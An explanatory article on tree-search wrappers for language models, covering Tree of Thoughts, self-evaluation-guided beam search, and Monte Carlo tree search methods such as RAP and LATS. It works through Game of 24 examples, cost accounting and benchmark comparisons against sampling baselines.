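# Tree search with language models that propose and score their own partial solutions

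## What a search wrapper is and the two questions it raises

A search wrapper is code that calls a language model many times to solve a single problem. It prompts the model for several possible next steps, prompts it again to rate each unfinished solution, and uses its remaining calls to continue the ones that rated well. The model is the *proposer* when it suggests steps. The *evaluator*, which does the rating, is often the same model with a different prompt, and sometimes a scorer trained for the job or a plain program. A *step* is the text the wrapper adds at one time, such as an equation or a paragraph, and a *partial solution* is the problem plus the steps written so far. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known wrapper of this kind. The idea comes from Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who from the 1950s on described problem solving as a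 search through a tree of partial solutions.

The model keeps no record of that tree between calls. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes a strict division of labour in which the code stores the tree and chooses which node to work on next, while the model is stateless. Every call therefore has to include the whole problem and all the steps so far.

### Drawing text from a language model

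A language model is a probability distribution over continuations of a text. It works one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) defines the probability of a whole continuation as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, times the probability that the text then ends.

Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a toy customer-service agent with only four possible next tokens. The model gives 64% to looking up the order, 20% to escalating the case, 14% to asking a question and 2% to denying the request. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, looks up the order on every run. Sampling escalates the case in about one run in five.

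Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the order lookup to 87%, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45% and raises that of the denial from 2% to 8%. A search needs some randomness because a proposer near temperature zero writes nearly the same step every time, leaving nothing to choose between. Too much randomness makes the steps less coherent.

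In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. For example, in the Game of 24, a puzzle that Yao and colleagues used as a test, the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic, using each exactly once, to get 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, it can solve the puzzle by writing 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Each equation stays in the context and later ones build on it, so a bad first equation usually ruins the attempt.

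### Many samples, one answer

The simplest way to spend more computation on a problem is to sample several complete solutions independently. We still need a way to choose which one to return.

Best-of-N samples N solutions and returns the one that the evaluator scores highest, such as the top-graded proof out of 20. Majority voting ignores scores and returns the most common final answer, so if 22 of 40 chains of thought end in "18", it returns 18. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method as self-consistency. With 40 samples per question, the method beat a single greedy chain of thought on arithmetic for all four models in the study. Voting only works when different samples can reach the same answer, so it doesn't work for essays.

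Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N samples is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. If each sample independently succeeds with probability s, then pass@N is 1 − (1 − s)^N. A model that is right one time in 20 has a pass@20 of about 64%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimated pass@k for computer programs by generating n = 200 programs per task, counting the number c that passed the unit tests, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that a random selection of k programs from the 200 includes at least one that passed. It is a less noisy estimate of pass@k than drawing k programs once and checking whether any pass.

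These measures can lie far apart on the same samples. On 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles, Yao and colleagues found that a single chain of thought from GPT-4 succeeded 4% of the time. A majority vote over 100 chains succeeded on 9% of the puzzles. Yet on 49% of them at least one of the 100 chains was correct. (Yao and colleagues call that last figure "best of k", but it relies on an oracle that knows which answers are right, which makes it pass@100 in the vocabulary used here.)

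The 49% is also much lower than the formula predicts. If GPT-4 had the same 4% chance of solving every puzzle, 100 independent tries would have solved about 98% of them. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula gives only an upper bound when it uses an average success rate, and that the shortfall grows as problems differ more in difficulty. GPT-4 had a fair chance on some puzzles but failed all 100 attempts on about half of the full set. A cleverer method than resampling would have room to improve results on the puzzles it never solved.

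The other gap, between 9% and 49%, is a failure of selection. As the sample grows, a majority vote settles on the model's most common answer. Bay and Yearick point out that when that answer is wrong, more samples only make it more likely to win. Best-of-N can do better, but its evaluator limits how much. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a 2026 analysis of imperfect verifiers, considers a system whose evaluator accepts or rejects each candidate and which returns one of the accepted candidates at random. With few samples, the result is close to what a perfect evaluator would give, apart from the correct solutions the evaluator wrongly rejects. With many samples, accuracy levels off. Suppose 5% of the samples are correct, and the evaluator accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then only about a third of the accepted solutions are correct, however many samples the model draws,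 even though pass@100 is above 99%.

Most of this trouble disappears when a program can check the answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran a model of that year on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250. They used repeated sampling without a tree, which is the baseline any search wrapper has to beat.

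### The vocabulary of classical search

Computer scientists had standard terms for search long before language models existed, and Sharon matches the parts of a wrapper to those terms one by one. The table applies the same terms to the puzzle with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13.

| Term | Meaning in classical search | In a wrapper playing the Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| State | A configuration of the problem | The puzzle plus "13 − 10 = 3", which leaves 3, 4 and 9 |
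| Successor | A state one move further on | The same text plus "9 − 4 = 5", which leaves 3 and 5 |
| Frontier | States in hand and still open to extension | All the unfinished solutions that the code may still continue |
| Heuristic | An estimate of how far a state is from the goal | The model's rating of whether 3 and 5 can still make 24 |
| Pruning | Discarding a state without exploring beyond it | Dropping "3 and 5", from which 24 is out of reach |
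| Backtracking | Going back to an earlier state to try another branch | Returning to 3, 4 and 9 and writing "9 − 3 = 6" instead |
| Goal test | A yes-or-no check for a solution | Does the expression equal 24 and use each number once? |

The backtracking row leads to a solution, since 4 × 6 = 24. A single chain of thought that had written "9 − 4 = 5" would have had to continue from that step.

The translation is imperfect in ways that affect what a wrapper can do. A state in a wrapper is a text. Writing 13 − 9 = 4 and then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves the same two numbers as writing those equations in the opposite order, but the texts differ, so the code treats them as two states and may explore both. Sharon lists reliably detecting such duplicates as an open problem.

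Classical search and language-model search differ more deeply in how they generate successors. A classical program can usually list every legal move, and it gets the same list each time. Possible next steps in prose are too numerous to list. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of only 20 tokens. The proposer therefore supplies a handful of steps, and a different handful if the code calls it again on the same state. The search can't explore a step that the proposer never writes, however good the evaluator is.

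Wrappers also differ from classical search in their heuristics. Classical heuristics estimate the remaining distance to the goal, and some provably never overestimate it, which lets an algorithm such as A* guarantee that it returns a shortest path. Wrappers mostly rate how likely a partial solution is to succeed. Sharon tabulated a dozen wrapper designs from the literature and found none that computed its heuristic from an explicit model of the problem. The ratings came from language models or other learned estimators, so the classical guarantees do not carry over. Pruning on such a rating can discard the branch that leads to the answer, and the common design that keeps only a fixed number of states at each depth cannot recover it.

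*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) likens an ordinary chain of thought to greedy best-first search, which always follows the option that looks best according to a heuristic. On this view, the heuristic in a chain of thought is in the model's weights, and Tree of Thoughts moves it outside the model into a separate prompt. This makes it seem possible to swap the heuristic for another.

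### Scoring a partial solution is not testing for the goal

Descriptions of wrappers often run the heuristic and the goal test together under the word "evaluation". Sharon separates them and remarks that some earlier accounts of Tree of Thoughts did not. His worked example comes from Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about restacking blocks. Block A starts on B, which sits on C, and the goal is to have C on B. Two moves in, with A on the table and B on top of A, the proposer offers three continuations:

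- Move A onto C. This is illegal, because B is sitting on A, and a validity check removes it.
- Move C onto B. The model estimates that no further moves are necessary. Three moves made plus none to come gives a total of 3.
- Move B to the table. The model estimates one further move, for a total of 4.

The code picks the second option because 3 is less than 4. At this point, the only evidence that the plan works is the model's output. The search stops and returns the plan only after a simulator executes the three moves and confirms that C is on B.

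Errors in the heuristic and the goal test have different consequences. A heuristic only has to rank partial solutions well enough, and misjudging one wastes computation or loses a branch. A mistaken goal test makes the system return a wrong answer as if it were correct. The heuristic and the goal test also tend to come from different sources. In the Game of 24, a few lines of code can run the goal test, while the heuristic is the model's guess. In creative writing, no program can do either job, and the Tree of Thoughts version of that task leaves both to the model. Three of the mathematics systems in Sharon's table have a goal test that compares the final answer with an answer key. This is fine for measuring a system, but the wrapper itself could never run the test because a user with a new problem has no key.

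### The two questions

The first question is about reach. *At equal cost, does a search wrapper reach solutions that independent sampling would not?*

"Would not" here means "would not within the budget", because ordinary sampling leaves every token some positive probability, unless a setting cuts off the unlikely ones, and so will eventually produce every finite text. The budget has to include the evaluator. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of the field, propose reporting the computation used by the proposer, the evaluator and any outside checking separately, along with elapsed time. They approximate the total as twice the proposer's parameter count times the tokens it processes, plus the same product for the evaluator, plus the computation used for checking. The evaluator's share can easily be the largest. A wrapper that writes ten candidate steps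 of 20 tokens each, and asks for three 50-token ratings of each step, generates 200 tokens of proposals and 1,500 tokens of ratings, so counting only the proposals would miss most of the generated tokens.

A search wrapper returns one answer, so the natural baseline is best-of-N sampling with the same evaluator and the same total compute. But a wrapper could beat that baseline merely by choosing better among solutions that sampling would also have found. Pass@N is a stricter baseline because no method of choosing among N samples can exceed it. A wrapper that beats pass@N with equal compute must be finding solutions that the independent samples missed.

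The second question is whether the system pursues a new goal as capably as the old one when someone changes only the evaluator's prompt. Theorists of optimization care because johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, proposed retargetability as the key property of general-purpose search. A retargetable search can take in a different goal and search for that instead. A wrapper appears to have this property, since its goal seems to be written in a few lines of English that anyone can edit.

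In Sharon's formal scheme, the evaluator, the proposer and the goal test all use the goal. The evaluator and the proposer both receive it in the problem statement that opens every state. Suppose someone rewrites only the evaluator's prompt, so that the evaluator rates the chance of making 36 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, which is possible because the four numbers add up to 36. The proposer's prompt still gives 24 as the target. A fair trial would leave that prompt, the search algorithm and the budget unchanged, and would check the final answers against 36. Since 36 may be an easier or harder target than 24, the trial should compare this wrapper with a second one in which every prompt names 36 from the start.

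## Tree of Thoughts: breadth-first and depth-first search over written steps

Using Tree of Thoughts requires four choices: how much text counts as one step, how the model proposes steps, how it rates them, and in what order the code explores them. Yao and colleagues made these choices separately for the Game of 24, a creative writing exercise and small crosswords. They ran the experiments in May 2023, mostly with GPT-4 and without extra training.

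### The four choices

A step should be small enough that the model can write several good and varied versions, and large enough that the model can judge whether it helps. A whole book is too long to write coherently as one step, and a single token is usually too small to judge. Yao and colleagues used one equation as the step in the Game of 24, one filled-in word in the crosswords, and a plan for the whole passage in creative writing.

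Tree of Thoughts generates steps in two ways. The code can send the same prompt several times and collect independent samples, which suits plans for a piece of writing because two samples are rarely alike. Independent samples of a step as short as an equation would often repeat each other, so for the Game of 24 and the crosswords the code requests a list in a single call. The earlier proposals are then in the model's context, which helps it avoid repeating them. The list can also include equations that the model would seldom write first in an ordinary chain of thought.

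The model can evaluate states by valuing each one separately or by voting across them. To value a state, it writes a little reasoning and then a number or a label. The reasoning combines a few trial continuations with common sense, such as the fact that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24. In a vote, the prompt lists all the candidates, the model picks the most promising one, and the code counts the picks over several calls. Yao and colleagues used votes for creative writing because the coherence of a passage is hard to score in isolation. However, a vote only compares the candidates with each other, so one wins even when all of them are bad.

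The last choice is the search algorithm. Yao and colleagues tried two:

```
BREADTH-FIRST
frontier = [problem]
repeat for each depth up to T:
    extend every state in the frontier with each step proposed for it
    rate all the resulting states
    frontier = the b states with the highest ratings
write the answer from the highest-rated state

DEPTH-FIRST
explore(state, depth):
    if depth > T: record the answer and return
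    for each proposed step, most promising first:
        if the rating of (state + step) is above the threshold:
            explore(state + step, depth + 1)
    return to the parent state
```

Breadth-first search in Tree of Thoughts is a beam search, because it keeps only b states at each depth, while textbook breadth-first search keeps them all. Depth-first search follows one branch until it finishes, runs out of proposals or reaches a state rated below a threshold, and then backtracks.

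### The puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 worked through

Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) reprints the Game of 24 prompts. The propose prompt contains one example, a list of eight equations for the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14, and then leaves a blank list for the new numbers:

```
Input: 2 8 8 14
Possible next steps:
   [eight equations, each followed by the numbers it leaves]
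Input: 4 9 10 13
Possible next steps:
```

At later depths the code inserts only the remaining numbers into the proposal prompt, since nothing else about the earlier equations affects what can follow. The number 24 isn't in this prompt. It appears only in the evaluator's prompts and the prompt for writing out the final answer, so changing the target number would require editing those prompts.

Suppose the proposer lists eight equations. For each one, the code sends the remaining numbers to the value prompt three times, and each call returns "sure", "likely" (the paper calls this "maybe") or "impossible". The code converts these labels to 20, 1 and 0.001 and adds up the three values for each equation. The ratings in this table are made up, and the last column is calculated from them.

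| First equation | Numbers left | Three ratings | Score | Kept? | Can it still make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes | yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | sure, sure, likely | 41 | yes | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, likely, likely | 22 | yes | yes |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | likely, likely, likely | 3 | yes | yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | likely, likely, impossible | 2.001 | yes | no |
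| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | likely, impossible, impossible | 1.002 | no | no |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible three times | 0.003 | no | no |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible three times | 0.003 | no | no |

With a breadth of 5, the code keeps the first five states. One of them is a dead end, which wastes some computation but doesn't endanger the solution.

In the second step, the code calls the proposer once for each of the five. The four live branches all arrive at the same pair of numbers, 4 and 6:

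- 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6
- 13 − 10 = 3, then 9 − 3 = 6
- 10 − 4 = 6, then 13 − 9 = 4
- 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6

These duplicates take up four of the five places, and a dead end takes the fifth. In the third step the proposer writes 4 × 6 = 24 for each live branch. One more call combines the three equations into a single expression, such as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, and the model then uses a separate evaluator prompt to judge whether the expression is correct. The prompts for these last two calls both include 4, 9, 10, 13 with a solution among their examples, so the puzzle illustrates the method well but would be a bad test of it.

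When Hugging Face ran the method with GPT-4 on the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8, some of the ratings were inconsistent or wrong. Over three steps, 11 proposal calls produced 47 candidates, and rating each of them three times took 141 evaluations. GPT-4 rated the numbers 1, 2 and 8, which make 24 as (1 + 2) × 8, once each as "sure", "likely" and "impossible". Later, two of its three ratings were "sure" for a state with only the number 6 left and no moves remaining. After the second step, only two candidates had any rating other than "impossible", but the search kept three others because its breadth was fixed at 5.

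### Results and costs in the Game of 24

The 100 test puzzles were numbers 901 to 1,000 in a collection of 1,362 sorted by how long people took to solve them. The token counts and costs below are averages per puzzle.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens generated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% | about 70 | not reported |
| 100 direct answers, best chosen by an oracle | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
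| 100 chains of thought, best chosen by an oracle | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 1 | 45% | not reported | not reported |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth 5 | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

In about 60% of the chains of thought, the first equation already made it impossible to reach 24. Like a chain of thought, Tree of Thoughts with breadth 1 can't undo an equation, but it compares several before choosing one. This alone solved 45% of the puzzles, nearly as many as an oracle would by picking a correct solution, where one existed, from 100 complete chains.

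Some of the improvement may come from the evaluator solving puzzles as it rates them. The value prompt's examples include trial calculations before the label, so when two or three numbers are left, the model often finds the rest of the solution while rating them. The chains of thought did not include these calculations. Yao and colleagues did not test how much of the gain came from the calculations and how much from the tree search.

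Yao and colleagues point out that Tree of Thoughts and the 100 chains generated similar amounts of text. But a search also sends a prompt with every call, and the 1,400 prompt tokens per puzzle they report for Tree of Thoughts don't fit its cost of $0.74. At OpenAI's prices at the time, 6 cents per thousand generated tokens and 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens, the generated text accounts for $0.33. The remaining $0.41 would pay for about 13,700 prompt tokens, ten times the reported number. That makes 19,200 tokens in all, the same total that *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives for Tree of Thoughts on this task. The 100 chains used about 8,900, less than half as many.

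Tree of Thoughts cost 1.6 times as much and processed 2.2 times as many tokens. With equal tokens, the baseline could have sampled about 216 chains, which Yao and colleagues did not try. Going from 1 chain to 100 raised the baseline's success rate by 45 percentage points, or 22.5 for each tenfold increase. If that rate continued, 216 chains would solve about 57% of the puzzles. This extrapolation is rough, but 57% is far enough below Tree of Thoughts' 74% that the larger budget probably doesn't explain the gap.

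The oracle also favours the baseline, but the search can end with up to five answers per puzzle. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, warn that multiple attempts inflate the success rate, and they measure the average correctness of the answers instead. The 74% also comes from a single run. A rerun scored 69%, according to the notes to the published code, which Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome* reproduces. With 100 puzzles, the standard error is between 4 and 5 points, so the two runs are consistent with each other.

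This is decent evidence that a wrapper helped GPT-4 find solutions that a similar amount of sampling would have missed. But the puzzle is unusually well suited to search. By the move counts in Chen and colleagues' paper, it has at most 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 sequences of moves, and a short program can try them all. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the running cost of Tree of Thoughts at about 100 times that of the plain model. They tried to express the benefit of many such techniques as an equivalent increase in training compute, but found too little data to do so for this one.

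The search order leaves room for improvement too. Breadth-first search works through every layer in full, so it can't stop early by following one promising path to a solution. Azarmehr and colleagues changed the search order but kept GPT-4, the same method of proposing steps and a similar evaluator prompt. Their code randomly picks the next state to extend from all the states found so far, with a strong preference for highly rated ones, and stops when it reaches 24. It solved 81% of the same puzzles with 15,300 tokens, counting a puzzle as solved if either of two runs succeeded.

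### Which role is the bottleneck?

Yao and colleagues repeated the Game of 24 experiment with GPT-3.5, a weaker model, in one or both roles.

| Proposer | Evaluator | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Weakening the evaluator lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points, while weakening the proposer lowered it by 43. Yao and colleagues concluded that generating the steps is the bottleneck in this game.

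Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with open models. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 proposed the steps, the average success rate was 33.8% with the same model as evaluator and 33.4% with the 8-billion-parameter version. When the small model proposed the steps, the rate was only 1.9% even with the large evaluator, lower than the 2.3% the small model achieved by answering directly. The first two steps were the hardest to propose well. Whichever model proposed them, less than a quarter of the equations were distinct and kept 24 within reach. In the third step, more than 78% met both conditions even with an 8-billion-parameter model.

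Evaluation still matters. When a model with 2 billion parameters rated the large model's proposals, success fell from about 33% to 10.8%. Chen and colleagues also tried an artificial evaluator whose accuracy they could set, and success rose with its accuracy for every proposer. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter evaluator with a 70-billion-parameter one gained little because the larger model was hardly any better at telling good steps from bad.

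### Crosswords, and what pruning throws away

Each crossword has a five-by-five grid and ten clues, and Yao and colleagues tested 20 of them. They used depth-first search because a solution takes up to ten steps. At each state, the code prompts the model five times for words to fill in, along with its confidence in each, and tries the words in order of combined confidence. A new word may not change letters already in the grid. The evaluator then judges whether any word could still fit each remaining clue. If it labels even one clue "impossible", the code abandons the state and backtracks. After at most 100 steps, the code returns the deepest state it has explored.

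| Version | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 60% | 20% |
| The same, with an oracle choosing the best state visited | 67.5% | 35% |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 5% |
| Without backtracking | 20% | 5% |

In the third row, the search found complete solutions to seven puzzles but returned only four of them, because the deepest state was not always the best.

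The evaluator also rejected correct answers. Small crosswords rely on rare and obsolete words, and GPT-4 judged some of these to be impossible. One was "agend", an old form of "agendum", which it treated as a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the search found the correct solutions to four puzzles but returned only one of them. The pruned search had failed to solve three of those four within its 100 steps. Pruning still helped on average, because without it the search used too many steps on hopeless grids.

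The test without backtracking is harder to interpret because that version also had less computation. It kept filling in the most promising clue and could overwrite earlier words, but it stopped after 20 steps, whereas the full search had 100. Azarmehr and colleagues cite a later run of Tree of Thoughts that kept backtracking but was also cut off at 20 steps. It got 39.5% of the words right and used 73,400 tokens per puzzle. The two runs come from different research groups, but together they suggest that backtracking and the larger budget each account for about half of the difference between 20% and 60%.

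These results don't show whether search beats sampling on crosswords. The chain-of-thought figures are averages over single attempts, each of which takes far less compute than a search of 100 steps. Yao and colleagues did not report how many puzzles a large number of independent attempts would have solved.

### How much was designed by hand

The search loop is short and works for any task, but most of what surrounds it is task-specific. For the Game of 24, people chose the size of a step, wrote the worked examples, picked the three labels and their weights of 20, 1 and 0.001, and set the breadth and the number of ratings. The crosswords needed other rules, such as one that turns the filled-in words into letter patterns for the remaining clues. Adding a task requires new task code and new prompts, according to the project's instructions as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The prompts also do not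 always carry over to other models. Chen and colleagues found that their open models did not understand the Game of 24 well with the original set-up, so they rewrote parts of it and added a filter to remove invalid equations before they reached the evaluator.

Creative writing, the task that needed the least design, asks for four paragraphs that end in four given random sentences. The model writes five plans and votes five times for the best one, then writes five passages from that plan and votes again. GPT-4 graded the passages for coherence from 1 to 10, and they averaged 7.56, compared with 6.93 for a chain of thought that also planned first. Some of the paper's authors compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred Tree of Thoughts in 41 pairs and chain of thought in 21, and found the other 38 similar. The search cost more than four times as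 much as a single chain, and the paper had no baseline that wrote five passages independently and voted once. Asking the model to revise its direct answer several times was simpler and scored slightly higher with GPT-4, at 7.67.

Yao and colleagues applied the same recipe, with no worked examples, to 100 questions each from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts. The model wrote five strategies, voted for one, wrote five solutions and voted again. Accuracy rose from 86% with chain of thought to 90% on GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. With only 100 questions per test, both gains could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues expected small gains because GPT-4 was already good at these tests and StrategyQA mostly depends on knowledge. A stronger baseline can erase such gains. In *Deliberate Reasoning in Language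 Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024), a majority vote over 32 chains from a smaller model beat Tree of Thoughts on GSM8K with about half the tokens.

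## Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search guided by the model's own scores

Breadth-first Tree of Thoughts uses each rating once, to choose which states to keep. Other procedures carry a score forward from one depth to the next, or revise it as the search produces new results. One recent method makes no evaluator calls and instead uses the probabilities the model assigned to the steps when generating them.

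### Stochastic beam search

*Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi et al., 2023) gives each new step two scores. P is the probability that the model assigned to the step when proposing it. C is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "A" when a second prompt shows it the solution so far and asks whether the latest step is "(A) Correct" or "(B) Incorrect". This way of computing C yields a graded score from a single call, but it requires token probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4 at the time.

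The score E of a partial solution multiplies these numbers over all its steps:

```
E = P(step 1)^λ × C(step 1)^(1−λ) × P(step 2)^λ × C(step 2)^(1−λ) × ...
```

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.5, so each step contributes the square root of P × C. The search then runs as follows:

1. Sample n next steps for each of the k partial solutions in the beam.
2. Run the correctness prompt on each new step to get C.
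3. Multiply the score of the parent by the new step's contribution.
4. Draw k of the candidates at random, without repeats, with probability proportional to exp(E/τ).
5. Lower τ and return to step 1, until the solutions are complete.
6. Return one solution, or take a majority vote over the final beam.

The lower the sampling temperature τ, the more strongly the draw favours high scores. For example, if one candidate has P = 0.64 and C = 0.25, for a score of 0.40, another has P = 0.36 and C = 0.81, for a score of 0.54, and only one can be kept, the second is chosen 57% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 80% of the time at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the procedure becomes ordinary beam search.

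In the main experiments, k was 5 and n was 16, so there were up to 80 candidates per step. The model was Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. For arithmetic, it wrote each solution as a Python program, one line per step, and an interpreter computed the answer.

On GSM8K, the search solved 80.2% of the problems with the combined score, 77.1% with P alone and 74.5% with C alone. A single program without search solved 72.0%. The model's explicit judgement of correctness (C) was therefore a worse guide by itself than the probability of the text (P). Because P comes from the proposer, editing the evaluator's prompt could change only C, which limits the effect on the combined score.

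The gain rose with solution length, from 5.5 percentage points on problems that took fewer than seven steps to 9.8 points on those that took nine or more.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Unlike beam search, Monte Carlo tree search starts again from the root on every iteration and uses the results of earlier iterations to decide which branches to explore. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Rémi Coulom's work on computer Go. It later became a core part of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Versions for language models have no opponent and look for one good sequence of steps.

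Two systems from 2023 brought the method to language models. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, built Reasoning via Planning (RAP), in which the model also predicts the situation that each step leads to, such as the new arrangement of the blocks in Blocksworld. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, built Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), in which the model can act on an outside environment and read the response. One iteration has four phases:

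1. **Selection.** Start at the root and repeatedly move to the child with the highest upper-confidence score, until reaching a state that has no children yet.
2. **Expansion.** Sample several next steps from that state and add each result to the tree.
3. **Rollout.** Continue from one of the new states to a finished solution. At each depth, RAP samples several steps and takes the one with the best immediate reward.
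4. **Backup.** Use the rewards to update the value of every state on the path.

The upper-confidence score of a child is

```
UCT = Q + w × √( ln N(parent) / N(child) )
```

Q is the child's current value, N counts visits, and w sets the weight on exploration. The second term is large for a rarely visited child, shrinks with each visit to that child, and grows slowly as the search visits its siblings.

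This example uses the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13 again, with w = 1 and ten visits to the root so far. The visit counts and values below are invented.

| First equation | Visits | Q | Exploration term | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.52 | 1.82 |

The search selects 13 − 9 = 4, which has the lowest value but only one visit. If the rollout reaches 24 and earns a reward of 1, the average of the two visits rises to 0.65, and the next iteration selects this branch again. If it earns 0.1, the average falls to 0.20 and the UCT score to 1.30, and the next iteration selects 10 − 4 = 6, whose score has risen to 1.39. Neither visit goes to 9 − 4 = 5, which has the highest value of the three but is a dead end.

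With too little exploration, the search would have stayed on that dead end. When Zhou and colleagues lowered w from 1 to 0.5, accuracy on one of their tasks fell from 63% to 55%. The formula also has no term for the remaining budget, so the search explores as freely near the end of a run as at the start. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) investigates selection rules that account for the remaining tokens.

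### What replaces the reward when nobody knows the answer

In Go, the rules determine who won, and that result is the reward. For problems with no such result, Hao and colleagues built rewards from four substitutes:

- the probability that the model assigns to the step;
- agreement, meaning the share of several sampled answers to an intermediate question that match the most common one;
- the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct;
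- a rule written for the task, such as counting how many of the goal's conditions the blocks now meet.

Their tests show how much the choice of reward depends on the task. In Blocksworld, step probability and the goal rule together gave a success rate of 88%, and adding self-evaluation raised it only to 91%. Step probability alone gave 46%, the goal rule alone 21%, self-evaluation alone 14% and no reward 2%.

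The pattern changed on the first 300 GSM8K problems, where agreement alone gave 49.0% accuracy after a vote over the search's answers. Adding self-evaluation raised this to 50.3%, while adding step probability lowered it to 44.3%. Hao and colleagues suggest that probability is informative for short, standardised steps such as "pick up the red block", but that incidental wording distorts it in free prose. Judging a block move is hard because it requires looking several moves ahead, whereas an arithmetic mistake is easier to spot once made.

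RAP also combines the rewards along a path. For GSM8K, it averages the rewards over the remaining steps of each path it has tried from a state, and sets Q to the highest average.

LATS gets its final reward from outside the model. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the reward came from an oracle that checked whether each answer was right. On the programming problems of HumanEval, the model wrote its own unit tests, and the reward was the share of them that a program passed. The benchmark's real tests scored only the program that the search finally chose. Unlike the HotPotQA set-up, the programming set-up needs no answer key and could work on a new problem, although the model's tests may be wrong.

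LATS gives a state the value λ × LM + (1 − λ) × SC before any outside result arrives. LM is a score, from 1 to 10 in the prompts, that the model gives after reasoning about the attempt so far. SC measures how often the model proposed the same action when sampled repeatedly. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the code includes it in later prompts. Information can therefore pass between branches, unlike in independent sampling.

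The intermediate scores were important even though an oracle checked the final answers. Removing the LM score reduced accuracy on HotPotQA from 63% to 37%, about the same as 50 separate attempts without a tree. Accuracy was 42% with depth-first search in place of Monte Carlo tree search, and 58% without the written accounts of failure. Each figure was measured on 100 questions.

### The results reported in 2023

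The table gives the main results with the baselines from the same papers. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as Wikipedia searches. In Reflexion, the model writes about its failed attempt before retrying the task. PrOntoQA consists of artificial logic problems with rules such as "every insect is six-legged".

| Search | Task | Model | Baseline | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
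| Beam search | GSM8K | Codex | 72.0%, one program | 80.2% |
| Beam search with a vote | GSM8K | Codex | 80.4%, vote over sampled programs | 85.5% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | Blocksworld, six-step plans | LLaMA 33B | 0%, any of ten sampled plans correct | 42% |
| RAP, 10 iterations with a vote | GSM8K | LLaMA 33B | 46.8%, vote over ten chains | 51.6% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | PrOntoQA | LLaMA 33B | 89.8%, vote over 20 chains | 94.2% |
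| LATS | HotPotQA | GPT-3.5 | 38%, 50 ReAct attempts | 63% |
| LATS | HumanEval | GPT-4 | 91.0%, Reflexion | 92.7% |
| LATS | Game of 24 | GPT-3.5 | 20%, Tree of Thoughts | 44% |

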